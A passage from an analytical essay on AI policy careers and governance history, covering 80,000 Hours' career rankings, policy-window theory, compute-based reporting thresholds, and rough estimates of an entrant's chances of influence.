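| Strict liability for accidents? | Clarify liability for concrete harms; no position on strict liability |
| Rules for autonomous weapons? | Not on the list |

Some of these answers were recent. A year earlier Muehlhauser had weakly favoured public funding for AI research, but he had since come to weakly oppose it because of new analyses. He warned that any of the 12 ideas could do more harm than good. As far as he knew, none was detailed enough to implement immediately, although experts had begun drafting. Muehlhauser was also on the board of Anthropic, a company such rules would affect, though he held no shares and took no pay.

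The shortage seems to have eased partly because people became willing to publish ideas they were unsure of. Governments had also done some of the groundwork. In October 2022 the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips, and Muehlhauser suggested using the technical cut-off in those rules to decide which chips to track.

One reader objected that the hardware proposal amounted to "a complete surveillance society", at least for computers, and hoped the country would rise up against it. More research on AI strategy might not have answered this objection, which was partly about how much surveillance people should accept.

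Other work that year showed more agreement, though on narrower questions. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, sent 92 experts 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do, and 51 replied. Of these, 98% agreed that the companies should assess risks before releasing a system, test it for dangerous capabilities, let outsiders audit it, restrict how people use it and have testers try to make it misbehave. Their answers don't show whether they wanted laws requiring these practices, and the 41 people who didn't reply may have been less enthusiastic.

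In September 2023, 80,000 Hours still found few public proposals ready for adoption and told readers that there was "no roadmap". A year later, *The AI regulator's toolbox* (2024) catalogued specific practices that, according to its introduction, earlier summaries had rarely described in detail. By 2025, one critic was complaining that many ideas had nobody to take them to decision-makers because there were, by the critic's estimate, at least three researchers for every advocate.

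### How one proposal became law

Reporting rules for large training runs are a good example of how a proposal developed, because much of the research is public. Training an AI model takes an enormous number of mathematical operations, and the total is the model's "training compute". A reporting rule requires developers to tell the government when a model's training compute crosses a set threshold.

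Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic presented an early version of the idea in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They proposed that governments regularly measure what AI systems can do and how people use them. One of their suggested pilot projects was to track who controlled the main inputs to AI, including computing power. Clarke listed their monitoring proposal a few months later. It was modest, since governments would rely on information that any customer could get, and companies wouldn't have to hand over their secrets. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that without such monitoring, AI would keep surprising governments, which would then pass hurried and uninformed laws.

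A rule based on computing power also needed evidence that compute was related to capability. Research on "scaling laws" provided this by showing that a model's errors fall fairly regularly as developers use more compute to train it. Other researchers estimated the compute used to train past models and found that it had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Together, these findings gave regulators a rough measure of how capable a model was likely to be, which they could estimate before training began.

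By 2023 several people were proposing compute as a trigger for regulation. Muehlhauser suggested defining frontier models by their capabilities or, more simply, by a compute budget, perhaps as much compute as $1 billion could buy. That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) called for more oversight of the most capable models and was one of the few papers to suggest a training compute threshold. Its authors included Whittlestone and Jade Leung, who had commented on Flynn's draft six years earlier.

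In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to notify the government if they planned or carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to describe how they protected the finished model from theft and share the results of their safety tests. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. Reaching 10²⁶ would therefore take around 10,000 of these chips running for a year, and more in practice, because chips rarely run at full speed.

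The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. If the computation used in the largest training runs quadrupled every year, it would take about 20 months to go from the European threshold to the American one.

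The order of events doesn't fit Flynn's plan well. Heim and Koessler, both at GovAI, published their detailed case for compute thresholds seven months after Biden's order and described the existing literature as relatively scarce. Governments had adopted the rule before researchers had finished working out its purpose. Research still made the rule possible, because writing the threshold required a way to measure compute and some evidence that compute tracked capability. But the timing doesn't prove that the officials who drafted the threshold got the idea from these papers.

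Heim and Koessler defended compute as a first filter. It's cheap to measure, hard to fake without making the model worse, and proportional to the cost of training, so the rules fall mainly on rich companies. But they called it a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. Developers keep learning to get the same performance from less compute. They can also improve a model after the main training run, sometimes as much as using 5 to 20 times more compute would have. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations might therefore perform like one trained with up to 2 × 10²⁶, which is over the American threshold. Heim and Koessler therefore wanted high compute to trigger closer inspection, and the safety measures required of the developer to depend on tests of the model itself.

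### Reporting rules in 2026

The American rule lasted 15 months, until President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The next month, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) noted that no known model had yet crossed 10²⁶ operations. Companies may have reported planned runs, but the rule ended before anyone had much chance to see whether it worked.

Some states have since passed their own laws. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #170* (2026) that a planned federal executive order on AI had been postponed indefinitely, while Illinois was about to enact SB 315, a variation on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. California's law kept the figure of 10²⁶ operations to define which models it covers. The Illinois bill added third-party audits, a measure Muehlhauser had listed and nearly everyone in the GovAI survey had supported for companies.

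The European threshold remains in force, but regulators still depend heavily on what companies tell them. Heim and Koessler had seen compute as a useful measure partly because outsiders, such as cloud providers, could verify it. That may be possible, but two years later *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical way to check a company's compute figures or detect a training run it hadn't disclosed. A company could also stay under a threshold by splitting up training, or by training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs.

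People in the field still disagree about how much to ask for. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid overregulating in the short term while building their ability to respond later. Flynn was similarly cautious, but he was advising individuals to prepare, not governments. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, along with protection for whistleblowers, so that officials learn of a dangerous model before its developer releases it. Ideally, governments would also know which capabilities to watch for and have tests that detect them, but research on the threats is at an early stage and existing tests often miss important abilities.

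## Why enter before governments were paying attention?

Brundage gave three reasons for people worried about advanced AI to start working on policy in 2017 instead of waiting for governments to take an interest. Putting a solution into practice could take a long time. Some questions would be easier to settle while AI was less advanced and fewer people had fixed views or interests to protect. And nobody knew when particular capabilities would arrive, so a sudden advance was possible.

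These are reasons to start work on the problem early. The case for starting a career early drew on Flynn's call for people to be ready to mobilise, and its fullest version came from Bowerman (2019), in *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy*, an article for 80,000 Hours. The organisation revised the article in July 2023 and now calls it *Working in US AI policy*, so some of the wording is later than the period. Nobody set the argument out as formal premises, but it comes to roughly this:

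1. A few moments will decide much of what governments do about advanced AI.
2. Nobody can tell in advance when those moments will come.
3. It takes years to gain the seniority and trust needed to influence them.
4. Few other people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI are preparing.
5. So people who want to influence governments on AI should enter policy now, before governments take an interest.

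The argument for entering early depends on both not knowing when the big decisions would come and promotions being slow. If people knew that the decisions would come in 2040, they could do something else until about 2030. If anyone could become a trusted adviser in six months, they could wait until the decisions were in the news. The small number of people preparing makes each extra person more valuable, but it has little bearing on when that person should start.

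The argument also depends on the assumption that these people would do better than whoever would otherwise have had the job. 80,000 Hours admitted it didn't know how far concern about the long-term effects of AI would help someone make better decisions than a typical talented official.

### Kingdon's policy windows

The idea that policy changes in short bursts comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who published *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* in 1984. Kingdon, who studied the US federal government, thought that noticing a problem, looking for possible solutions and choosing one went on separately, in three "streams", and could happen in any order.

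*Travelling Far and Wide?* (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022) describes the three streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem, perhaps because unemployment rises, an accident happens or an existing programme fails. In the policy stream, experts propose, criticise and combine ideas. An idea is more likely to survive if it is workable and affordable, fits the experts' values and could win political support. The politics stream includes elections, interest groups and the "national mood", which is what politicians believe the public wants.

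A policy window is a short period in which someone can bring problems, policies and politics together. A crisis or a change of government can open one. Kingdon called the people who use these windows "policy entrepreneurs". They often already have a favourite proposal and are looking for a problem to attach it to. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, most windows close before anyone has used them, because attention moves on quickly while proposals for major change take much longer to develop. Kingdon wrote that once a window opens "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch" (quoted in Cairney, 2018, *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*).

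80,000 Hours later applied the theory to careers in *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from November 2025. One of its examples of a window is the period after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Congress took about six weeks to pass the PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance. In another example, when COVID-19 arrived, officials turned to long-time biosecurity specialists, who became trusted advisers on major decisions almost overnight. Someone who took up the subject in March 2020 would have lacked the necessary knowledge and contacts.

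Kingdon's theory supports preparing in advance, but his policy entrepreneurs wait around government with a solution ready, and the AI field of 2017 didn't have one. That lack might even have kept a policy window from opening. According to Cairney, Kingdon thought policymakers don't dwell on problems they can't solve. If that is right, people in government jobs couldn't just wait for AI to get attention and count on researchers to supply the policies afterwards.

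The theory also only partly supports the claim that nobody can predict when the important moments will come. Cairney cites a study of Canadian politics by Michael Howlett, who found that elections were the most frequent source of windows. US presidential election dates are known in advance, so people can plan to be free to change jobs that winter, even if they can't know whether the winner will care about AI. In his guide, Brundage similarly advised people to position themselves to join or leave government during big shifts in power.

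The theory is also so flexible that it is hard to test. Researchers published 311 studies applying it between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries, and Cairney complains that most scholars use it superficially. It helps explain why a policy passed when it did, but it gives no figure for how often policy windows open or how long they last. Someone deciding whether to spend ten years preparing for one would want to know both.

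### Critical junctures

A policy that a government adopts during a window may not last. Biden's reporting rule, for example, was gone after 15 months. Longtermists cared more about decisions with lasting effects, which 80,000 Hours described using another term from political science, "critical juncture".

In *The Study of Critical Junctures*, Capoccia and Kelemen describe a model in which institutions stay fairly stable for long periods and occasionally go through brief phases when more dramatic change is possible. Choices made in those phases close off alternatives. The stable periods are "path-dependent", meaning that earlier choices make some later ones much harder. Suppose a government decides to control AI by limiting chip exports. It hires export specialists, companies hire lawyers who know the rules, and allies pass matching laws. A different approach might be better ten years later,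 but they would all have to start again.

Individuals may matter more than usual during a critical juncture, which Capoccia (2016), in *Critical junctures*, defines as a situation of uncertainty in which important actors' decisions determine which path an institution takes. An adviser to one of those actors might have more effect in a month than in the previous decade.

For the AI version, 80,000 Hours drew on suggestions from Ben Garfinkel, the researcher who had commented on Flynn's draft:

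- Tensions over AI might help cause a war that does irreversible harm to civilisation.
- There might be one brief chance to set up a better-coordinated international order.
- AI might allow a political system, such as a totalitarian one, to entrench itself.
- The winner of a race to develop AI might gain disproportionate influence over later choices, such as how to handle other important technologies.

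80,000 Hours acknowledged weaknesses in this idea. AI might develop gradually, with no decisive moment. Early advantages might also fade. The industrial revolution gave some Western countries an economic and military lead that lasted a couple of centuries but is now eroding. Even if the industrial revolution was a critical juncture, a smart, motivated person living through it might not have known how to make it go better.

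The organisation thought junctures were most plausible if AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work arrived suddenly or unexpectedly. It suggested that readers might focus on these scenarios, where they could have the most effect. Focusing on them strengthens the case for entering early, because a sudden advance would leave no time to get promoted. It also makes success less likely, because officials would have to decide what to do about a technology that few of them had expected.

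In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) used the history of nuclear weapons to show what preparation might involve. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his ideas helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee a dangerous arms race. But when governments tried to agree on international control in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on details no one could have foreseen, including Soviet espionage, disputes over Eastern Europe and the personalities involved. The most serious plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, relied on technical experts such as Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves nearly stopped it, and in Dafoe's view Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the United Nations, distorted it and argued for it poorly.

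Dafoe concluded that a detailed plan for controlling AI, written many years in advance, was almost guaranteed to fail. He still thought planning was worthwhile because of what people learn from it. He also thought the field should have experts in many subjects who could adapt and whom powerful people trusted. This partly answers the objection that early entrants had no policies to propose. But the nuclear negotiations failed even though some of the world's best experts were close to the people in charge, so the example is a better argument for seeking that access than for expecting it to lead to success.

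### A timing example

The value of entering early depends on how long a policy window lasts and whether another one follows. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes ten years to reach a senior post in government, and that a window opens in 2023 and closes within the year. Someone who entered in 2013 becomes senior just in time, but someone who entered in 2018 doesn't become senior until 2028, and someone who entered in 2021 not until 2031.

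Most entrants never become senior, and most senior officials don't work on AI. 80,000 Hours used 10% as a typical entrant's chance of reaching a senior role. If a senior official then has a 20% chance of being in the right office when the window opens, the person who entered in 2013 has a 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% chance of being senior and in the right office, while the other two have no chance.

The table shows how this changes under different assumptions about the window.

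| Year of entry | Open in 2023 only | Open from 2023 to 2028 | Separate windows in 2023, 2028 and 2033 | One year, equally likely to be any from 2020 to 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2% | 2% | 4.9% | 1.7% |
| 2018 | 0% | 2% | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| 2021 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0.9% |

If there are three windows, the person who entered in 2013 will be senior for all of them, provided they become senior at all. Their chance of being in the wrong office every time is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, which leaves a 49% chance of being in the right one at least once. Multiplying by the 10% chance of becoming senior gives 4.9%. This assumes that whether they are in the right office in 2023 doesn't affect their chance of being in the right one in 2028, which would be wrong if they stayed in the same irrelevant office throughout.

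The last column is closest to the position of someone choosing a career, who doesn't know the date. The person who entered in 2018 is senior for 12 of the 20 possible years, so their chance is 12/20 of 2%, or 1.2%. Waiting until 2021 would reduce it to 0.9%. They could make up for that loss by spending the three years on something that raised their chance of being in the right office from 20% to about 27%.

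Becoming known as an expert is one way to raise that chance. 80,000 Hours pointed out that entrants need luck or have to predict which part of government will win the disputes over who is in charge of AI. But officials may consult a well-known expert whichever part makes the decision. Which part is responsible can depend on how people describe a problem. Cairney gives the example of smoking in public places, which was a matter for the UK parliament at Westminster while people treated it as a health and safety issue. Once they treated it as a public health issue, the Scottish Parliament could ban it. Cairney had expected many more such shifts but didn't see another in the next ten years.

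The zeros in the table depend on the assumption that junior staff have no influence, which is too strict. *AI policy in the US government*, a more recent career review from 80,000 Hours, says that even people in fairly junior roles can make a big difference, because decision-makers often defer to agency employees and congressional staff. Suppose that a junior employee in the right office has a tenth of a senior official's influence, and that juniors also have a 20% chance of being in that office. In 2023, each of the later entrants then has an expected influence of 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.02, where 1 is a senior official in the right office. The person who entered in 2013 has 0.02 from the chance of being senior, plus 0.018 from the 90% chance of still being junior, for a total of 0.038. Under these assumptions, entering early roughly doubles a person's expected influence.

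Brundage's guide came out in 2017, so if a senior post takes ten years to reach by the ordinary route, nobody who started a government career because of the guide could have reached one that way before 2027, which was too late for 2023. The guide could still have helped people who were already partway to a senior post, or who expected more windows later. 80,000 Hours also described a shortcut, rising through academia or a think tank and then moving into a political appointment, but called it extremely competitive.

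### Waiting for a moment that may not come

80,000 Hours expected the median person in AI policy to have little social impact, but recommended the path because the impact in the best cases could be very large. It said that to have much influence, entrants would have to be in the right place at the right time and know what to do there. There would also have to be critical junctures, and the problem of getting countries and companies to cooperate would have to be solvable, but not so easy that it would solve itself. The organisation thought it unlikely that all of these conditions would be met.

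The main consolation was that the experience would be useful elsewhere. Someone in the national security agencies could work on preventing pandemics or war between great powers if their work on AI turned out to be unnecessary. This is a good reason to think a government career would not be wasted, but it matters less to someone who, because of AI, gave up another field where they could have done more good.

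The chance to influence policy might also come before people were ready to take it. By November 2025, 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* said that readers who expected the most important decisions within three to five years should probably focus on AI earlier in their careers. It suggested considering jobs as congressional staff, which often require only a bachelor's degree and can lead to quick promotion. *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (2026), also from 80,000 Hours, advised people with similar expectations to avoid qualifications that take a long time, such as PhDs.

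Uncertainty about dates is a reason to enter early, but it doesn't determine what to do next. A law degree, for example, makes sense for someone preparing for 2035 but takes too long for someone preparing for next year. 80,000 Hours has usually advised people to stay flexible and gain skills that are useful in many jobs. That is reasonable, but a generalist may not know enough about AI to be the person officials call in a crisis.

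People also change during a long wait, and effective altruists call a gradual shift in what someone cares about "value drift". Someone who joins the government to reduce the risk of catastrophe might, after ten years, care more about their department or their next promotion. 80,000 Hours warns that it may be hard to stay focused on AI safety in government because most colleagues won't be prioritising it. If 5% of entrants lost interest or left each year, about 60% would remain after ten years, and the 2% chance in the timing example would fall to 1.2%.

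Knowledge of AI can go out of date within a decade. Someone who learned about the technology in 2013 would have had to relearn much of it by 2023. Knowledge of how a bill gets through Congress ages more slowly, which is one argument for spending the early years on general policy work. Political contacts can lose their value suddenly, since someone appointed under one party may find it hard to work for an administration of the other.

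### The danger of attracting attention

Many people who enter a field early will want to talk about it, and they could do harm by persuading governments to act before anyone knows what to do. Brundage had already warned about arms races. In its more recent review, 80,000 Hours worried that advocates might make AI safety look like the cause of one political camp, and so easier for opponents to dismiss. Advocates might also suppress very beneficial technology.

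A policy can also be reasonable when people think of it but outdated by the time it takes effect. 80,000 Hours compares AI with the American opioid epidemic. Public concern gave Congress an opportunity to act, and it passed major laws in 2016 and 2018. These mainly dealt with prescriptions, but by then illegally produced fentanyl was driving the increase in deaths, which continued through 2022. AI may change faster than the epidemic did.

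The reply is that people can take government jobs and follow Todd's advice not to push proposals in their first years. Brundage's point about fixed views is also a reason not to stay silent for too long. If companies and officials are going to form opinions on AI anyway, it may be easier to influence them before they do. The reply is weaker if hundreds of people follow the advice, because officials would probably notice that many of their new colleagues shared the same worry, even if none of them had proposed a policy.

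### Working at a laboratory first

Someone who accepted that they should prepare early could still do so outside government. 80,000 Hours generally preferred a policy job at a leading AI company to a similarly senior one in Washington. It expected the companies to matter more to AI's development in the near term, and they had fewer senior people, so each of those people probably had more influence. Employees would also learn more about AI and spend less time on unrelated work. 80,000 Hours told people who could get into a top-ten computer science PhD programme to consider technical safety research, although it thought someone with both technical and political skills could be very effective in policy.

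Dafoe founded GovAI and later left for Google DeepMind, whose leaders he had been advising informally. He told 80,000 Hours that being inside the company helped him have the most impact, because he could better understand its decisions and advise more of the people making them.

80,000 Hours replied that a person could do both, because moving from policy work at a leading company into government would probably be fairly easy. This still supports preparing early, but it undercuts much of the argument for entering government early. Starting the slow climb through the civil service at once is worthwhile only if people can't join later at a higher level, and 80,000 Hours thought some could. However, it considered key governments more neglected than the top laboratories, which favours government for someone who would be equally good at either.

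### Preventing bad policy

Even people who miss the window can do a lot of useful work in government. Federal employees told 80,000 Hours that they were rarely responsible for remarkably good things happening. More often, they thought, they had done good by stopping colleagues from adopting policies that would have caused unintended harm. 80,000 Hours expected the same in AI, and thought this made it easier to have a positive influence than people usually imagine. For example, an official could do good by noticing that a draft rule would encourage companies to hide safety problems.

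If this is how most influence works, the timing example gives too much weight to a single year. Someone who enters in 2018 can spend several years catching mistakes before a window opens and continue after it closes. Junior staff can also do some of this work because they often see drafts before their superiors do.

The evidence for it is thin, though. It comes from officials' accounts of their own careers, and 80,000 Hours said it had been unable to vet the examples of impact they gave. People may also remember the bad ideas they stopped more readily than the good ones. Recognising a bad AI policy was also difficult when Flynn could find plausible arguments on both sides of so many questions. Some mistakes are obvious to anyone who understands the technology, and an early entrant was well placed to catch those. But there were few AI policies to check before governments took an interest.

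## Why did 80,000 Hours rank the path so highly?

80,000 Hours made its first explicit list of priority paths in 2017. According to its *Annual review December 2017* (2017), staff chose the paths by surveying leaders in the effective altruism community, working out what was holding back progress on the top problems, and judging which paths they could most easily help people enter. AI safety policy and AI safety strategy were separate entries, and the organisation had previously focused less on both.

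Technical AI safety was still 80,000 Hours' largest focus that year, but the organisation also hired Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, to work full-time on AI policy. His job was to find the most serious shortages of people in the field and fill them. If that went well, 80,000 Hours planned to consider similar specialists for its other top paths.

### Where the path stood on the list

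By 2018, 80,000 Hours had merged the two entries into one, AI policy and strategy, and ranked it first of ten, followed by technical research on AI safety and then grantmaking. In its review that December, 80,000 Hours (2019) again listed AI policy first among its examples of priority paths, and said that a lack of skills was holding back its priority areas more than a lack of money.

Todd was more careful about the order in a November 2019 interview, *Benjamin Todd on the key ideas of 80,000 Hours* (Wiblin, Harris and Todd, 2020). He said the paths were "not really ranked", but that AI policy was at the very top and 80,000 Hours had "doubled down" on it over the previous year or so. He also said people paid too much attention to the rankings, which were meant to give them ideas to compare with their other options.

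| Year | Position of AI policy |
|---|---|
| 2017 | On the first list, as two entries with no stated order |
| 2018 | First of ten |
| 2019 | At the top of about ten, loosely ranked |
| 2020–2022 | A priority path, order unclear |
| 2024 | Second until August, then first |
| 2026 | Several separate paths, with no overall rank |

It is hard to say when the path lost first place. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) announced that AI governance and policy had swapped places with technical safety research and was now first, so technical research must have moved ahead at some point after November 2019, possibly after 2022. A June 2020 post by 80,000 Hours about careers beyond the priority paths implies that AI policy was still a priority path, and Todd's review of the path came out in November 2021, but neither shows which path ranked first.

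80,000 Hours returned the path to the top of its list in 2024 mostly because of recent developments. There were many more jobs, governments seemed readier to act, and people with strong technical records were choosing to work on policy. Companies were also resisting rules meant to reduce risk, so the field might need more people to argue for those rules. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that when it first recommended the path, very few jobs dealt with the most important problems, and the work largely meant researching "nascent ideas". It had first ranked the path at the top because of what it expected the path to become, and some of this had happened by 2024.

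By June 2026, 80,000 Hours no longer listed AI policy as a single path. Its *Top career paths* has more than 20 entries, six of them marked "key bottleneck". One of the six is technical governance, which combines technical expertise with policy work. Policy research, US government policy jobs and technical safety research don't have the mark. 80,000 Hours still rates the US government jobs "Recommended", which means that they may be the best option for someone well suited to them.

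80,000 Hours made these rankings by judgement, not a formula. Arden described the process in *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, a later discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. As website director, Arden started from the previous list and combined the views of staff and outside advisers. The organisation had published numerical scores for problems but stopped, because its views weren't really based on them and the scores made those views look too precise. It also ranked a career lower if hardly anyone could follow it.

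A path could also drop in the ranking because people took the advice. Todd said in 2019 that operations management had moved down the list after readers filled many of the vacancies. The ranking therefore reflected both how important 80,000 Hours thought the work was and how much it wanted more people to do it.

### Bowerman's case for government

In a January 2019 article, Bowerman explained why Americans in particular should consider careers in AI policy. He told 80,000 Hours' podcast that people often asked him why the US government mattered so much for the long-term effects of AI and how anyone got into such a career.

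According to a summary that 80,000 Hours posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the article drew on interviews with three senior government officials, three congressional staffers and three federal employees in science and technology jobs. Bowerman and his colleagues also talked to outside advisers to the government, researchers at AI laboratories and universities, and experts at foundations and nonprofits.

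This is a reasonable range of people to ask about how government works, but a weaker basis for estimating an entrant's chances, because senior officials are people whose careers went well. Someone who had left after five frustrating years might have given a different account.

According to the summary, the 2019 article argued that the US government was likely to be a key actor in AI and might either contribute to a race that neglected safety or prevent one. Good outcomes seemed more likely if more thoughtful people in government understood AI and cared about its long-term effects. The article called the career "high-risk, high-reward" and said there was room for "hundreds of people".

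Most of the detail is available only in the July 2023 revision, which is slightly more cautious. It changed the 2019 summary's "a chance" of having little social impact to "a significant chance", and added "potentially" to the claim that there was room for hundreds of people. The revised article gives four reasons for choosing the career: the government is powerful, individuals can influence it, it lacks people with AI skills, and a government career is a good option even for someone who never works on AI.

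### Power and a shortage of skills

The US federal government spends about $6.4 trillion a year, which 80,000 Hours compared with the combined annual revenue of the world's 19 largest companies. It can also tax and regulate companies, bring antitrust cases against them and require them to put government contracts first. 80,000 Hours expected the government to get involved in advanced AI because governments usually respond when a technology changes society quickly, and because the US armed forces rely on having better technology than their rivals.

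A reader of the forum summary asked whether AI policy in the European Union might be a good career for non-Americans. 80,000 Hours replied that it probably would be, but that few if any of the very top AI companies were there, apart from DeepMind, which would soon be outside the EU because of Brexit. This is a stronger argument for the United States than the size of its budget, because a government that can regulate the leading developers directly has options that an equally rich government elsewhere doesn't.

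The evidence of a skills shortage came from conversations and conferences. Senior staff in governments and AI laboratories told 80,000 Hours that they struggled to find experienced people. Speakers at every national security and technology conference that 80,000 Hours staff had attended complained that the government lacked AI expertise.

80,000 Hours admitted that much of this demand was probably for machine learning engineers and other technical specialists, although there also seemed to be demand for policy staff who understood the technology. The shortage is therefore a good reason for an engineer to consider government, but a weaker one for a political science graduate who has taken an online course in AI.

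Officials who wanted AI experts didn't necessarily want people who worried about catastrophe. An agency might have wanted someone to improve its logistics software. The article treated the shortage of people thinking about catastrophic risks as a separate problem, based on 80,000 Hours' own judgement rather than reports from employers.

### How much money does an official control?

To show that individuals could matter in such a large organisation, 80,000 Hours described officials who had started programmes worth tens of millions of dollars or moved billions to better uses. It also pointed out that elected politicians deal with many subjects and rely on specialists when they set priorities. Finally, it divided the government's discretionary budget, the part that Congress sets each year, by the number of people at different levels.

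The text gives this budget as $1.2 trillion, but the figures in the table only work with $1.7 trillion. According to a footnote, the budget had risen to $1.7 trillion in 2022, so someone probably updated the table and left the old number in the text. The last column below shows the results with the smaller budget.

| Group | People | Published budget per person | Using $1.2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
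| Federal employees, except postal workers | 2.3 million | $700,000 | $520,000 |
| Federal employees in Washington | 370,000 | $4.6 million | $3.2 million |
| Senior Executive Service and political appointees | 12,000 | $142 million | $100 million |
| Political appointees | 4,000 | $425 million | $300 million |

The Senior Executive Service is the layer of officials just below the political appointees. Career civil servants fill most of its roughly 7,000 posts.

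The mismatch makes the published figures about 40% higher than the budget in the text would give, but double counting is a bigger problem. Each row divides up the whole budget again, so if a political appointee, a senior civil servant and a junior analyst all work on the same $100 million programme, the money counts towards the average for each. 80,000 Hours acknowledged this and called the figures more of an upper bound. It guessed that they greatly overstate junior staff's influence and understate senior staff's.

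Even a correct table would contain little information about AI. Most of the money is unrelated to AI, and officials can't simply move funds from, say, housing to AI safety. Some of the actions 80,000 Hours cared about most, such as negotiating an agreement to avoid a race, would cost very little. The table shows that senior officials have large responsibilities, but a reader can't use it to compare a government career with technical research.

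### The chance of reaching a senior post

80,000 Hours estimated that an average federal employee in Washington would spend 6% of their career in the Senior Executive Service. It called the model behind this estimate "very simplistic" because the model assumed that only Washington employees could be promoted into the service.

In a model like this, the average share of a career spent in senior posts should equal the share of jobs that are senior. The article's figures give 7,000 ÷ 370,000, which is about 2%, not 6%. Including all 4,000 political appointees would raise it to only about 3%. 80,000 Hours didn't show its calculation, so it may have used different numbers.

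The correction matters less than it might seem, because the share of a career spent in the service differs from the chance of getting in. Most people spend no time there and a few spend many years. Suppose everyone works in government for 40 years, and those who reach the service stay for 8. Its 7,000 posts would then have 7,000 ÷ 8 = 875 openings a year. The 370,000 Washington jobs would have 370,000 ÷ 40 = 9,250 new entrants a year, so about 9% of them would eventually reach the service.

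If people worked in government for only 20 years on average, twice as many would compete for the same openings and the chance would fall to about 5%. So 10% is plausible for someone who stays a whole career, but optimistic for a typical employee who might leave.

80,000 Hours expected its readers to do better than average. It reported a common belief in Washington that graduates of Yale and Harvard law schools were more likely to reach the top, but had no data on this. It had estimated that graduates of those schools had between a 1 in 12 and a 1 in 8 chance of getting into Congress if they tried. Those odds are close to 10%, but they are for a different job and a small group, so they may not apply to someone with an ordinary degree.

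### Why about 200 people?

The revised article also gives a rough basis for the estimate of "hundreds of people". 80,000 Hours wanted at least 20 senior officials who understood advanced AI, because it expected at least 20 senior offices to be involved. If a typical entrant had about a 10% chance of reaching a senior role, this would take 20 ÷ 0.10 = 200 entrants. It also wanted dozens or perhaps hundreds of academics to study AI policy, as others had done for nuclear weapons and cybersecurity.

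Both inputs are imprecise. The 20 offices are a guess about how a future government would divide up the work, and 200 entrants would produce 20 senior officials only on average. If each entrant had an independent 10% chance of becoming a senior official, the chance of getting at least 20 would be only slightly better than even. Raising that chance to 90% would take about 260 entrants.

A bigger problem is that someone could reach a senior role in an office that doesn't deal with AI. The calculation starts with 20 offices that do, but the 10% is the chance of reaching any senior role. If only one in five of the people promoted worked in a relevant office, 200 entrants would fill four of the 20 posts, and it would take 1,000 to fill them all. People who planned their careers around AI could probably do better than one in five, since they would choose which agencies to join. But 80,000 Hours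 made no allowance for people being promoted in other offices, so its estimate of 200 is probably too low.

The calculation also leaves out what these people would otherwise have done. 80,000 Hours acknowledged this and said that additional entrants would become less valuable as the field grew, though it thought that point was still a long way off. Even so, having room for 200 people doesn't make the career the best choice for each of them.

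### High expected value, little impact for most

80,000 Hours could rate the career highly while expecting little impact from the median entrant, because a few people might have an enormous effect. Suppose an entrant who reaches a senior post does 100 units of good and everyone else does 1. If 10% of entrants reach a senior post, the average is 0.10 × 100 + 0.90 × 1 = 10.9 units, although the median is 1.

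The argument that government is a good fallback matters most to the 90% who don't reach a senior post. They learn to manage people, analyse problems and deal with competing interests, skills they can use in other socially useful jobs. 80,000 Hours thought that influential policy jobs generally looked good to later employers, although an entry-level one often carried less prestige than a job at a top consulting firm.

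The fallback has drawbacks, though. Government jobs pay much less than private-sector ones, and people who want quick promotion often work up to 80 hours a week. Senior officials also need to know about many subjects, so an entrant would probably spend most of their time on things other than AI, and some of what they learned would be useless elsewhere.

Reaching a senior post wouldn't guarantee success either. 80,000 Hours noted that countries have a poor record of solving difficult problems together. Governments have discussed limits on carbon emissions for about three decades, while global emissions have continued to rise. The Montreal Protocol, which took effect in 1989, was much more successful. It cut the gases that damage the ozone layer, but those gases mattered less to the economy and were cheaper to replace.

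AI might be easier to deal with than carbon emissions if only a few countries or companies can build the most advanced systems, or harder because being ahead could be so valuable. The 100 units in the illustration above already have to include the chance that a well-placed official tries and fails to bring about an agreement.

### Government or an AI company?

The article's preference for policy jobs at leading AI companies is in some tension with its case for government. The revised version lists Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Intel and OpenAI. That list can't date from 2019, because Anthropic didn't exist until 2021, but people were already comparing company jobs with government ones. In early 2019, 80,000 Hours interviewed three OpenAI staff members, and one of the topics was whether to work at OpenAI or in government.

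Preferring companies weakens the case for starting in government. It is still consistent with ranking AI policy as a whole highly, because 80,000 Hours had always counted company jobs as part of the path.

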